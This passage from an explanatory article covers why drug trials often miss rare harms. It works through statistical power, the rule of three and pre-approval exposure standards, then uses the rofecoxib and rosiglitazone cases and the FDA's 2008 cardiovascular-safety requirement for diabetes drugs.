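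Readers of a run-in or withdrawal trial therefore need to know how many people started each phase, how many left and why, and how many died or became seriously ill, including after they left. They also need side-effect rates calculated from everyone who took a first dose. Readers can do much of this calculation from PARADIGM-HF's published counts, but not from a summary that gives only the rates after randomization.

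For a drug aimed at patients with a particular marker, readers also need to know how accurate the test for the marker is, what share of patients have it, and what evidence there is about those who don't. FDA encourages companies to include some patients without the marker in their trials unless earlier studies or a strong biological reason show that they will not respond. This matters most when doctors are likely to prescribe the drug to them anyway, because if only 10% of patients have the marker, harm to the other 90% could outweigh the benefit.

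The FDA largely lets companies decide whether to enrich a trial, and will approve a drug tested only in selected patients. It asks them to explain the selection in the protocol and the study report, and to describe it on the drug's label along with any limits on who is likely to benefit. It can also request studies in a broader population after approval.

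## Trial size and the detection of rare harms

A trial can miss a serious harm because it is too small, even if it enrols ordinary patients and records every side effect that occurs. Companies usually enrol enough patients to show a benefit, and the benefits that justify a drug are usually much more common than its serious harms.

Suppose an antidepressant raises the share of patients who improve from 35% to 45% and doubles the share who develop a serious heart problem, from 1% to 2%. A trial with 500 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting the benefit but only about a 25% chance of detecting the harm. On average, five people on placebo and ten on the drug would have a heart problem, and chance often produces a gap of that size. If the trial found no significant increase in heart problems, that would be only weak evidence that the drug is safe.

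The number of patients needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer. The last two rows of this table come from *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013), and the other rows are calculated with the same formula.

| Risk without and with the drug | Chance of detecting the harm with 500 patients per group | Patients per group for an 80% chance |
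|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 99% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 25% | about 2,300 |
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | almost none | about 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 in 5,000 | almost none | about 117,700 |

*Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates* (Tsang, Colley and Lynd, 2009) raised this problem for randomized trials in general. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 184 drug trials from four leading medical journals. In 47% of them, the researchers ran significance tests on harms recorded as present or absent that the trials lacked the power to detect. Most of the trials relied at least partly on patients to mention side effects unprompted, and only 29% described the questions used to ask about side effects.

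When events are few, counting or excluding a handful of them can change the conclusion. In PROactive, a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone with about 2,600 patients in each group, 14 people on the drug and 6 in the control group had bladder tumours. The investigators excluded the 11 tumours found in the first year because they judged that the drug could not have caused them, which left 6 against 3. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, considered a year long enough for the drug to have had an effect. They would exclude only one benign tumour in the control group, which leaves a statistically significant difference of 14 against 5.

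### When a trial finds no cases at all

If a drug causes a certain harm in a proportion p of patients, the probability that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the risk, after no cases in n patients = 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three for samples of more than 30, to remind doctors that an operation reported to have no complications may still carry a risk. If a company has given its drug to 1,700 people, about the typical number before approval, and none has had liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 570. At that rate, there would be almost 1,800 cases among a million users.

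A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people has an 18% chance of not appearing in a group of 1,700 people, and a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 has an 84% chance.

The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review trials, therefore suggests asking how many patients a trial had, how long they were followed and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms. Researchers may also notice a case without suspecting the drug. Liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old would raise suspicion, but a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis would not, because such people have heart attacks anyway. Small increases in common diseases are therefore among the hardest harms to find.

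### How many people take a drug before approval

The main international standard is guideline E1, which the FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995). It covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should have taken the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

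The guideline acknowledges that this is not enough to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It also applies the rule of three to the 100 long-term patients, by which the one-year risk of a serious reaction is probably no more than 3% if none of them has one. A 3% risk would be far too high for a drug that relieves hay fever. The long-term patients often have no control group followed over the same period, which makes it harder to tell whether the drug caused their illnesses.

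Under E1, companies should study more patients in situations such as when animal studies or related drugs have raised a concern, when the benefit is small, or when the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint. Regulators can therefore cite the guideline to demand larger safety studies. It came from the International Conference on Harmonisation, and three of the conference's six sponsors at the time were drug industry associations. Companies thus helped to write the standard they would have to meet, although regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan had to endorse the text. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the current version.

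Duijnhoven and colleagues counted how many people had taken each of 200 new drugs that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, did the same for 498 drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Both counts include people who took a single dose.

| | Approved 2000–2010 | Approved 2011–2023 |
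|---|---|---|
| Median number exposed, ordinary drugs | 1,708 | 1,787 |
| Median number exposed, orphan drugs | 438 | 333 |
| Ordinary drugs for long-term use with over 1,000 people treated for a year | 25 of 84 (30%) | 58 of 154 (38%) |

The median for ordinary drugs has changed little since the late 1980s, when it was 1,480 for drugs approved in the United Kingdom. But orphan drugs now make up a larger share of approvals, so the median for all new drugs fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to under 900 in most years from 2017.

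Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of ordinary long-term drugs falling short of E1's six-month standard rose from 20% to 46%. Most of this rise probably comes from how the studies counted drugs with missing figures. Bouwman and colleagues classed 71 drugs as falling short, including 57 with no usable figure for six-month use, whereas Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that drugs with missing figures met the standard. The share of drugs known to have had fewer than 300 patients treated for six months rose only from 7% to 9%.

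Vaccines are the exception, and are tested in a median of 9,772 people before approval. Companies give vaccines to healthy people, most of whom would not catch the disease during the trial even without the vaccine, so they need large trials to show a benefit as well as to look for harm.

### What doctors and regulators learn later

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of almost 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had a significant new safety problem. There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications to doctors and the public. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

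*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that FDA took a safety action after approval on 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. These drugs seem to have new safety problems more often than those Downing and colleagues studied, but the paper counted ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not. Only six of the 52 got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

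These figures show that trials before approval often miss important harms, but not that regulators were wrong to approve the drugs, since most stayed on sale with better instructions. Nor does a lack of withdrawals show that a drug is safe. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that European safety plans have been adequate, partly because only one drug in their study, a skin gel called ingenol mebutate, left the market for a stated safety reason. But weak surveillance would also produce few withdrawals. In the trials of ingenol mebutate, 1,165 people had used the gel for at most three days, so the trials could hardly have revealed its link to skin cancer.

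### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, belonged to a new class of painkillers meant to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, about 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks. But if 0.4% of patients would have a heart attack in a year without the drug, and the drug doubled that risk, a trial would need to follow about 5,800 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many people in Merck's trials had taken rofecoxib for only weeks or months.

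Merck had already begun VIGOR, a much larger trial, to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. It enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin and anyone who had recently had a heart attack or bypass surgery. Bombardier and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000.

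| Patients affected | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and other serious stomach events | 56 | 121 |
| The most dangerous of these, such as major bleeding | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks in the published article | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks including three left out of the article | 20 | 4 |

The trial succeeded on the question Merck had designed it to answer, since rofecoxib seemed to prevent 21 dangerous stomach events. But there were also 16 more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with the comparison drug (20 versus 4). If the two drugs had carried the same risk of heart attack, a split at least this uneven would have occurred by chance about once in 650 trials.

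The three missing heart attacks happened after the cutoff date for reporting heart problems, which Merck had set a month earlier than the cutoff for stomach problems. The journal's editors later called this an untenable feature of the design and said that neither they nor the trial's academic authors had known about it. The omission mattered because the article attributed much of the excess to a small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, it reported 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a difference that was not statistically significant. All three missing cases were in this larger group, so the true count was 12 against 4.

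Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not that rofecoxib had harmed them. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain a fivefold difference on its own, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 15, and even at the lower end naproxen would have had to prevent 41%. VIGOR had no placebo group, however, so it could not rule out that naproxen accounted for part of the difference. In April 2002, the FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label, and Merck continued to sell the drug.

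Merck's APPROVe trial detected rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk, although Merck was running it to test whether the drug could prevent bowel growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The 2,586 participants were to take either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or placebo for three years. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, a rate 1.92 times as high on the drug (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

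The excess in APPROVe was about seven events per 1,000 patients a year. Around two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it, so if the same excess applied to them, the drug was causing about 14,000 events a year. Merck at first said the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, but the journal published a correction in 2006 because the statistical analysis did not support this claim.

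### What the earlier trials could have shown

Researchers disagree about how soon Merck and the FDA could have known about the heart attack risk. Jüni and colleagues (2004) added up, year by year, the heart attacks in randomized trials of rofecoxib for arthritis and back pain. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib (1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. But nearly half of the heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, so the combined result could not fully settle whether naproxen was protective.

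Konstam and colleagues (2001), some of whom were Merck scientists, compared rofecoxib with naproxen and with placebo separately. Rofecoxib patients had 1.69 times as many heart attacks, strokes and related deaths as naproxen patients, but 0.84 times as many as placebo patients. These results seemed to support Merck's explanation, but the confidence interval for the placebo comparison ran from 0.51 to 1.38, so the data were also compatible with rofecoxib increasing these events by more than a third.

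After the withdrawal, lawsuits gave outsiders access to Merck's data. Ross and colleagues (2009) pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials. In the trials finished by the end of 2000, the risk of death or a clot-related event was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, but the confidence interval was wide (0.93 to 5.81). By April 2002, the ratio was 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80). The placebo-controlled trials alone were worrying in 2000 and fairly convincing about two and a half years before the withdrawal. Some of the researchers had been paid consultants for people suing Merck, and they knew which harm to look for, but Merck already had the results they used.

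### Is the small size of safety studies deliberate?

In theory, companies prefer studies that are unlikely to detect harm, but they may also keep safety studies small for reasons unrelated to avoiding unfavorable results.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to larger trials. Detecting that a drug doubles the risk of a 1-in-1,000 harm takes a trial of about 47,000 patients. At an assumed $20,000 each, the trial would cost $940 million, about 27 times the average cost of a late-stage trial. It would also delay the drug for patients who could benefit from it. Duijnhoven and colleagues accept that such trials are impractical before approval. They propose instead that 1,000 to 1,500 people take a long-term drug for an extended period, which would lower the rule-of-three limit on the rate of an unobserved harm from 3% to 0.3% or less.

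For over a third of the recent long-term drugs, companies had treated more than 1,000 people for a year, over ten times the number E1 calls for. This is evidence against companies generally doing only as much long-term testing as the rules require, although some may have needed that many patients to show a benefit.

Trials without a commercial sponsor are not obviously better at finding harms. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, industry-funded trials had about twice as many patients as those funded by non-profit institutions. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* (de Vries, Schoevers and colleagues, 2023) calculated the power of thousands of trials of drugs, psychotherapy and alternative treatments for mental illness. The median trial had 21% power to detect a doubling in the odds of a yes-or-no harm, such as nausea, and 24% power to detect an equally large yes-or-no benefit.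 Power was higher for outcomes measured on a scale, at 78% for harms such as weight gain and 32% for benefits such as fewer symptoms. If weak tests of harm were mainly a commercial strategy, we would expect tests of benefit to be clearly stronger. But de Vries and colleagues did not separate company trials from the rest, so their overall figures could hide such a difference among company trials.

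Internal documents released in the rofecoxib lawsuits provide the best evidence of intent. In November 2004, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on emails that Merck scientists exchanged in 1997 about a planned stomach trial. In one, a scientist warned that if patients could not take aspirin, those on rofecoxib would have more blood clots than those on an older painkiller. In another, a scientist suggested keeping people at high risk of heart disease out of the trial, so that a difference in heart problems would not be evident. If the report is accurate, at least one person at Merck considered designing a trial to hide a possible harm.

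Merck also had a legitimate reason to exclude aspirin users, because aspirin damages the stomach and would have obscured the difference Merck wanted to measure. Merck said the messages had been taken out of context. It never completed a trial designed specifically to measure rofecoxib's effect on the heart, but it later arranged to combine the heart data from three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. Merck is also unlikely to have been set on avoiding evidence of harm, because it gave over 4,000 people twice the usual dose.

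Merck had a different motive for ADVANTAGE, its trial of rofecoxib against naproxen. Hill and colleagues (2008) found from internal documents that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial, mainly to get doctors used to prescribing the drug. It enrolled about 5,500 patients for only 12 weeks. Merck could evidently recruit thousands of patients when it had a commercial reason to, which weakens the argument that larger safety trials are impractical. A longer trial with a placebo group would have shown much more about the drug's effects on the heart, but it would also have been more expensive and harder to justify to patients in pain.

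Such documents exist for only a few drugs, nearly all of which led to lawsuits because someone had already found a problem. They show that a company may think about a trial's power to reveal harm, but they cannot show how common this is.

### Studies required after approval

Because trials before approval cannot find rare harms, regulators rely on studies of drugs already in use. Until 2007, the FDA had little power to order such studies for safety reasons, and most were voluntary commitments by companies. Reviews cited by Duijnhoven and colleagues found that companies were slow to start and finish them, if they did so at all. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, passed partly because of rofecoxib, let the FDA require a study of a known or suspected serious risk and fine companies that fail to carry it out. The act is now one of four legal authorities under which the FDA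 can demand studies after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

Before turning to a large trial, FDA must conclude that reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health records will not answer the question, and then that an observational study (one in which researchers follow patients without assigning their treatment) will not do so either.

Woloshin and colleagues (2017) checked the status of 614 studies that companies had agreed or been required to conduct for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, the companies had completed 54% of the studies and not started 20%. Some studies need longer than that, but millions of people may take a drug in the meantime.

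In Europe, 82% of the drugs that Bouwman and colleagues examined had plans for extra safety monitoring, and drugs tested in fewer than 1,000 people were more likely to have commitments for further studies. An early EMA review reported good progress on such studies, but Duijnhoven and colleagues point out that the review counted starting a study as progress.

Even a completed study can be uninformative. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that Korean rules required. None had a comparison group, so none could show whether patients on the drug had more illness than similar people not taking it.

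*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used comparison groups. The researchers chose 1,250 patients on the painkiller because they could recruit that many in two years. They calculated that if none of these patients had liver problems, the risk would be below 2.4 per 1,000. They also claimed 80% power to rule out a risk more than 1.05 times that of 10,000 comparison patients, assuming 0.5% of them had liver problems. If the 1.05 is a ratio of risks, the claim cannot be right, because only about six cases would occur on the drug, enough to rule out roughly a tripling.

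In a review cited by Singh and Loke, about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on reports from doctors and patients. These reports work best for harms that are otherwise very rare. Soon after the epilepsy drug felbamate went on sale, doctors reported cases of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, at several times the normal rate, and regulators acted quickly. But heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose arthritis patient has one has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

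Health records can help with these more common illnesses. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and medical records for diseases that are unusually frequent among users of a drug. But people who take a drug differ from those who don't, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Singh and Loke report that observational studies and trials gave compatible estimates of harm in 93% of 58 comparisons. However, they counted estimates as compatible if their confidence intervals overlapped, which is more likely when the intervals are wide.

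A large required trial can also clear a drug of a suspected harm. Pfizer's original trials of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, had largely excluded people with mental illness or heart disease, both common among smokers. After reports of suicidal behaviour, FDA put a boxed warning on the drug and required a trial that included people with psychiatric conditions. The trial, EAGLES, enrolled about 8,000 smokers and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems. FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, ten years after approving the drug.

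## Rosiglitazone and the heart-safety trials required of diabetes drugs

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2008, because the drug was suspected of also causing heart attacks, the FDA told every company developing a drug for type 2 diabetes how large an increase in heart risk its trials had to rule out. Companies still paid for the trials and ran them, so the episode is a good test of what happens when a regulator, rather than the sponsor, decides how informative a trial must be.

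### Approval on blood sugar

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for the damage diabetes does to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and a drug can improve blood sugar while harming the heart. Diabetes trials typically lasted three to six months, too short to show much about a drug's effect on heart attacks.

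Rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which can lead to heart failure, and it raises LDL cholesterol. European regulators rejected the drug in 1999, authorised it in 2000 and asked GSK for a long-term study of its effects on the heart. Annual sales reached about $3.3 billion while that study was under way, according to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020). In 2006, GSK gave regulators its own combined analysis of several trials, which suggested that rosiglitazone increased the number of patients whose hearts received too little blood.

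### Forty-two trials with few heart attacks

In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic made the problem public in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. The paper pooled 42 trials in which 15,560 patients had taken rosiglitazone and 12,283 had taken placebo or another diabetes drug. The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), which for an event this rare means an estimated increase in risk of about 43%. For death from heart disease and related causes, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval (0.98 to 2.74) included 1, so the data were also consistent with no effect.

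Only about 0.6% of the comparison patients had a heart attack, so a result based on almost 28,000 people depended on fewer than 200 events. Many of the trials had no heart attacks, and researchers disagreed about how to handle those trials.

If a trial gives 200 people rosiglitazone and 100 people placebo, and nobody has a heart attack, the risk ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Nissen and Wolski left such trials out. Critics objected that this discards evidence that heart attacks were rare on the drug. Another option is to add half a heart attack to each group. The risks then become about 0.25% and 0.5%, so rosiglitazone seems to halve the risk, although the trial provided no evidence that it did. A third method adds amounts that depend on the size of each group, which gives a ratio of about 1.

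Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, reanalysed the trials because findings based on so few events can vary substantially with the choice of method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of rosiglitazone and its relatives, notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some alternative methods, though all the pooled analyses it discusses showed a trend towards more heart attacks or related events. Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis in 2010 with 56 trials and 35,531 patients. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that they found 28 to 39% more heart attacks on rosiglitazone, and a similar increase when they included trials without events.

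The companies and researchers behind these trials had not designed them to measure heart risk, and no statistical method could fully correct for that. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to FDA in 2010. In 15 of them, nobody had a major heart event, and in another 21 only one group had any. In two-thirds of the trials, more of the comparison patients than of the rosiglitazone patients dropped out. If researchers stopped recording events when patients left, they would have followed rosiglitazone patients for longer and had more time to record heart attacks among them, which would make the drug look worse than it was.

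In July 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk with rosiglitazone, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug's class. The FDA strengthened its warnings but left the drug on the market.

### The trial that should have settled the question

European regulators had requested the RECORD study. GSK paid for it, and two GSK employees sat on its nine-member steering committee. The trial randomized about 4,450 patients who were already taking one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone and half added the older drug they were not yet taking.

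RECORD's composite primary endpoint was death or hospital admission from cardiovascular causes (diseases of the heart and blood vessels). It was a non-inferiority trial, which rosiglitazone would pass if the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 1.20. The planners expected 11% of patients a year to have such an event, which would have given the trial 99% power, but the actual rate was 2.8%. With the 644 patients who had an event, a drug no worse than the comparison treatments had only about a 64% chance of passing.

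Rosiglitazone still passed, as Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) reported in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* after an average of five and a half years of follow-up.

| Patients affected | Rosiglitazone (2,220) | Older drugs (2,227) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or hospital admission | 321 | 323 | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) |
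| Heart attack | 64 | 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| Stroke | 46 | 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) |
| Heart failure causing admission or death | 61 | 29 | 2.10 (1.35–3.27) |

Most of the events in the first row were not heart attacks, so it gives little information about heart attack risk. If rosiglitazone had raised heart attacks by 43% and had no other effect, there would have been 80 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, compared with 56 in the comparison group. The primary endpoint would have risen by only about 7%, well within the margin.

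The second row covers heart attacks directly, but its interval includes both no effect and a 43% increase. The result was about 0.6 times as likely if the drug raised the risk by 43% as if it had no effect. A reader who at first thought these two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of harm from 50% to 37%. Home and colleagues called the heart attack data inconclusive. RECORD did confirm that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, with about one extra case for every 385 patients treated for a year.

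RECORD was also open-label, so patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The researchers chose this design because patients in the two groups would need to start insulin at different times. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient was taking judged the reported events, but it depended on doctors who did know to report them. Patients on rosiglitazone also ended up taking more statins, which prevent heart attacks. Home and colleagues calculated that this difference could have lowered the hazard ratio for the main result by no more than 2%.

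### Restrictions, a second reading and their removal

In 2010, European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA began to restrict its supply to a special programme using mail-order pharmacies. The FDA's advisers had suggested that the low event rate in the RECORD trial might reflect poor detection and handling of events, so the agency required GSK to commission an independent review of every death and every possible heart attack or stroke in the trial.

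The Duke Clinical Research Institute reevaluated RECORD, and Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) reported the findings in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. Reviewers searched the original records for suspected events, including ones that RECORD's own committee had never seen. They counted 68 patients with heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 60 on the older drugs, a hazard ratio of 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59), almost the same as in the original analysis. The FDA lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone in 2013.

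The review was good evidence that RECORD's committee had not misjudged events in GSK's favour, but it was much less able to correct for events that nobody had recorded. Information on heart attacks, strokes and related deaths was complete for only 83% of patients, and the reviewers considered the records sufficient to classify fewer than half of the deaths. The review also could not increase the trial's statistical power, and the confidence interval for heart attacks was almost as wide afterwards as before.

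GSK later let outsiders analyse its records of individual trial participants. Wallach and colleagues analysed 33 trials with 21,156 patients and found that the odds of a heart attack, heart failure or death from any cause were 33% higher on rosiglitazone (9 to 61%). The odds ratio was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure alone and 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) for heart attack. Adding trials with only summary results available lowered the odds ratio for heart attack to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35).

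The patient-level data contained more heart attacks than GSK's summaries for 26 of the 29 trials that earlier researchers had analysed from those summaries. Patient-level data can also contain errors, or at least disagree with other records. The counts of fatal events in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* differed from those in other reports for four trials, according to a 2021 correction to the paper.

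Rosiglitazone is now known to cause heart failure. It is still uncertain whether the drug causes heart attacks, but the original estimate of a 43% increase in risk was probably too high. By 2020, most countries had removed the drug from the market, and few American doctors still prescribed it.

### Two limits for every new diabetes drug

Evidence from other trials, besides those of rosiglitazone, also contributed to FDA's new policy. Muraglitazar, a related drug that never reached the market, had roughly doubled the rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes in its early trials. In ACCORD, a trial that compared intensive with ordinary lowering of blood sugar, more patients had died in the intensive group. In July 2008, FDA asked its advisers what to do, and most of them thought companies should rule out an increase in heart risk of somewhere between 20 and 40%.

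FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the guidance that followed in December, divided the task into two stages. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial to show that it was below 1.3. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) called this a middle path, because some safety advocates had wanted full heart trials before approval.

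The guidance also said that an independent committee, unaware of which treatment each patient received, should judge cardiovascular events in all phase 2 and 3 trials. Those events had to include heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes. Companies should enrol older and sicker patients, and would probably need controlled trials lasting at least two years. Guidance is formally only a recommendation, but the FDA could back it up by refusing approval or using its new power to order safety trials.

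As with survival in cancer trials, statistical power here depends on the number of events. If D events fall about equally in two groups of the same size, the natural logarithm of the estimated risk ratio has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 2/√D. To pass with a limit of M, the trial needs

ln(estimated ratio) + z₁ × 2/√D < ln M

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. If the drug has no effect, the estimates vary around ln 1, which is zero. A 90% chance of passing requires room for another z₂ = 1.28 standard errors of bad luck. Setting (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√D equal to ln M gives

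D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln M)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611. If 3% of patients have an event each year, a company could collect 611 events by following 7,000 patients for about three years. At 1% a year, it would take almost nine years, which is one reason to enrol people at high risk.

These limits reverse the company's incentive. The next table compares a reader who is reassured by "no significant increase" with one who requires a 30% increase to be ruled out.

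| Chance of a reassuring result | Trial with 40 events | Trial with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| No significant increase, harmless drug | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| No significant increase, drug that raises risk by 43% | 80% | under 1% |
| 30% increase ruled out, harmless drug | 13% | 90% |
| 30% increase ruled out, drug that raises risk by 43% | 1% | 0.1% |

The first standard favours small trials, as in the earlier examples. A small trial will probably not meet the second standard even if the drug is harmless, so a company that believes its drug is safe has to collect more events.

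The limit of 1.8 was much less demanding. In a trial with 122 events, a drug that raised risk by 43% would have about a one in four chance of passing. FDA added that companies and reviewers should consider the estimate as well as the confidence interval, because an estimated 50% increase in risk would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

### What the trials found

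In a background paper for its advisers, FDA (2018) compared the data on three drugs under review when the guidance appeared with the data from the trials that followed. The last column below shows the largest increase in risk that a trial could not rule out if it found the same risk in two groups of equal size.

| Drug | Evidence | Heart events | Increase still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | Trials before approval | 40 | 86% |
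| | SAVOR-TIMI | 1,222 | 12% |
| Liraglutide | Trials before approval | 38 | 89% |
| | LEADER | 1,302 | 11% |
| Alogliptin | Trials before approval | 18 | 152% |
| | EXAMINE | 621 | 17% |

The earlier figures may even make the data look better than they were, because they came from side-effect reports that no independent committee had checked. The patients were different too. At most 13% of those in saxagliptin's phase 3 trials had a history of coronary artery disease, whereas nearly 80% of those in SAVOR-TIMI had established cardiovascular disease.

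By 2018, companies had completed outcome trials for eight drugs under the guidance. None showed an increase in the main composite of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and some showed a reduction.

| Drug and trial | Main composite endpoint | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin, SAVOR-TIMI | No increase | More hospital admissions for heart failure |
| Alogliptin, EXAMINE | No increase | Similar estimate for heart failure, but not significant |
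| Lixisenatide, ELIXA | No increase | |
| Exenatide, EXSCEL | No increase | |
| Liraglutide, LEADER | Reduced | |
| Semaglutide, SUSTAIN-6 | Reduced | |
| Empagliflozin, EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Reduced | Mainly fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| Canagliflozin, CANVAS | Reduced | More amputations |

The policy was meant to find harm, so the benefits were a surprise. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 3.7% of patients on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo, a difference of about one death prevented for every 45 patients treated over roughly three years. RAPS, a publication for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk as well as blood sugar.

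The trials also revealed harms that the guidance had not targeted. Saxagliptin's effect on heart failure would have been very hard to detect in its original trials, and it did not show up in the composite endpoint that FDA used to judge safety. FDA could not tell whether alogliptin carried the same risk, because EXAMINE was shorter and recorded fewer cases of heart failure.

Companies could still choose which high-risk patients to enrol and how long to follow them. EXAMINE and ELIXA enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, while LEADER and EXSCEL included some with no history of such events. Patients in LEADER were treated for about a year and a half longer than those in ELIXA. FDA says such differences might explain why some drugs in a class seemed to protect the heart and others did not. These differences make it harder to rank the drugs, but they do not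 undermine the finding that none of the eight caused a large increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

### What the requirement cost

SAVOR-TIMI enrolled 16,492 patients. At the $20,000 per patient assumed earlier for a large safety trial, it would have cost about $330 million, more than nine times the cost of the average late-stage trial. A small company might abandon a useful drug if it could not raise that much. The first limit could also delay approval, since a company whose ordinary trials produced too few events had to run another trial before applying.

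Companies could recover some of this money if their drug turned out to protect the heart, because they could then promote it for that purpose. The requirement was therefore less burdensome for companies that expected a benefit than for those that expected only to show that their drug did no harm.

Companies kept developing diabetes drugs after the guidance, and FDA approved 13 new non-insulin drugs for type 2 diabetes in the following decade. But a list of approvals leaves out the drugs that companies dropped, or never began to develop, because of the cost of the required trials. Some of those may have been dangerous, in which case the policy worked without leaving visible evidence, and others may have been good drugs that patients never received. The size of either effect is hard to judge from the 13 approvals without an estimate of how many drugs would have been approved under the old rules.

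The case for testing every drug also depends on how many are harmful. Eight safe results out of eight don't prove that few are. If 31% of diabetes drugs raised heart risk, there would still be a 5% chance that eight picked at random were all harmless.

### A divided vote and a draft that remains a draft

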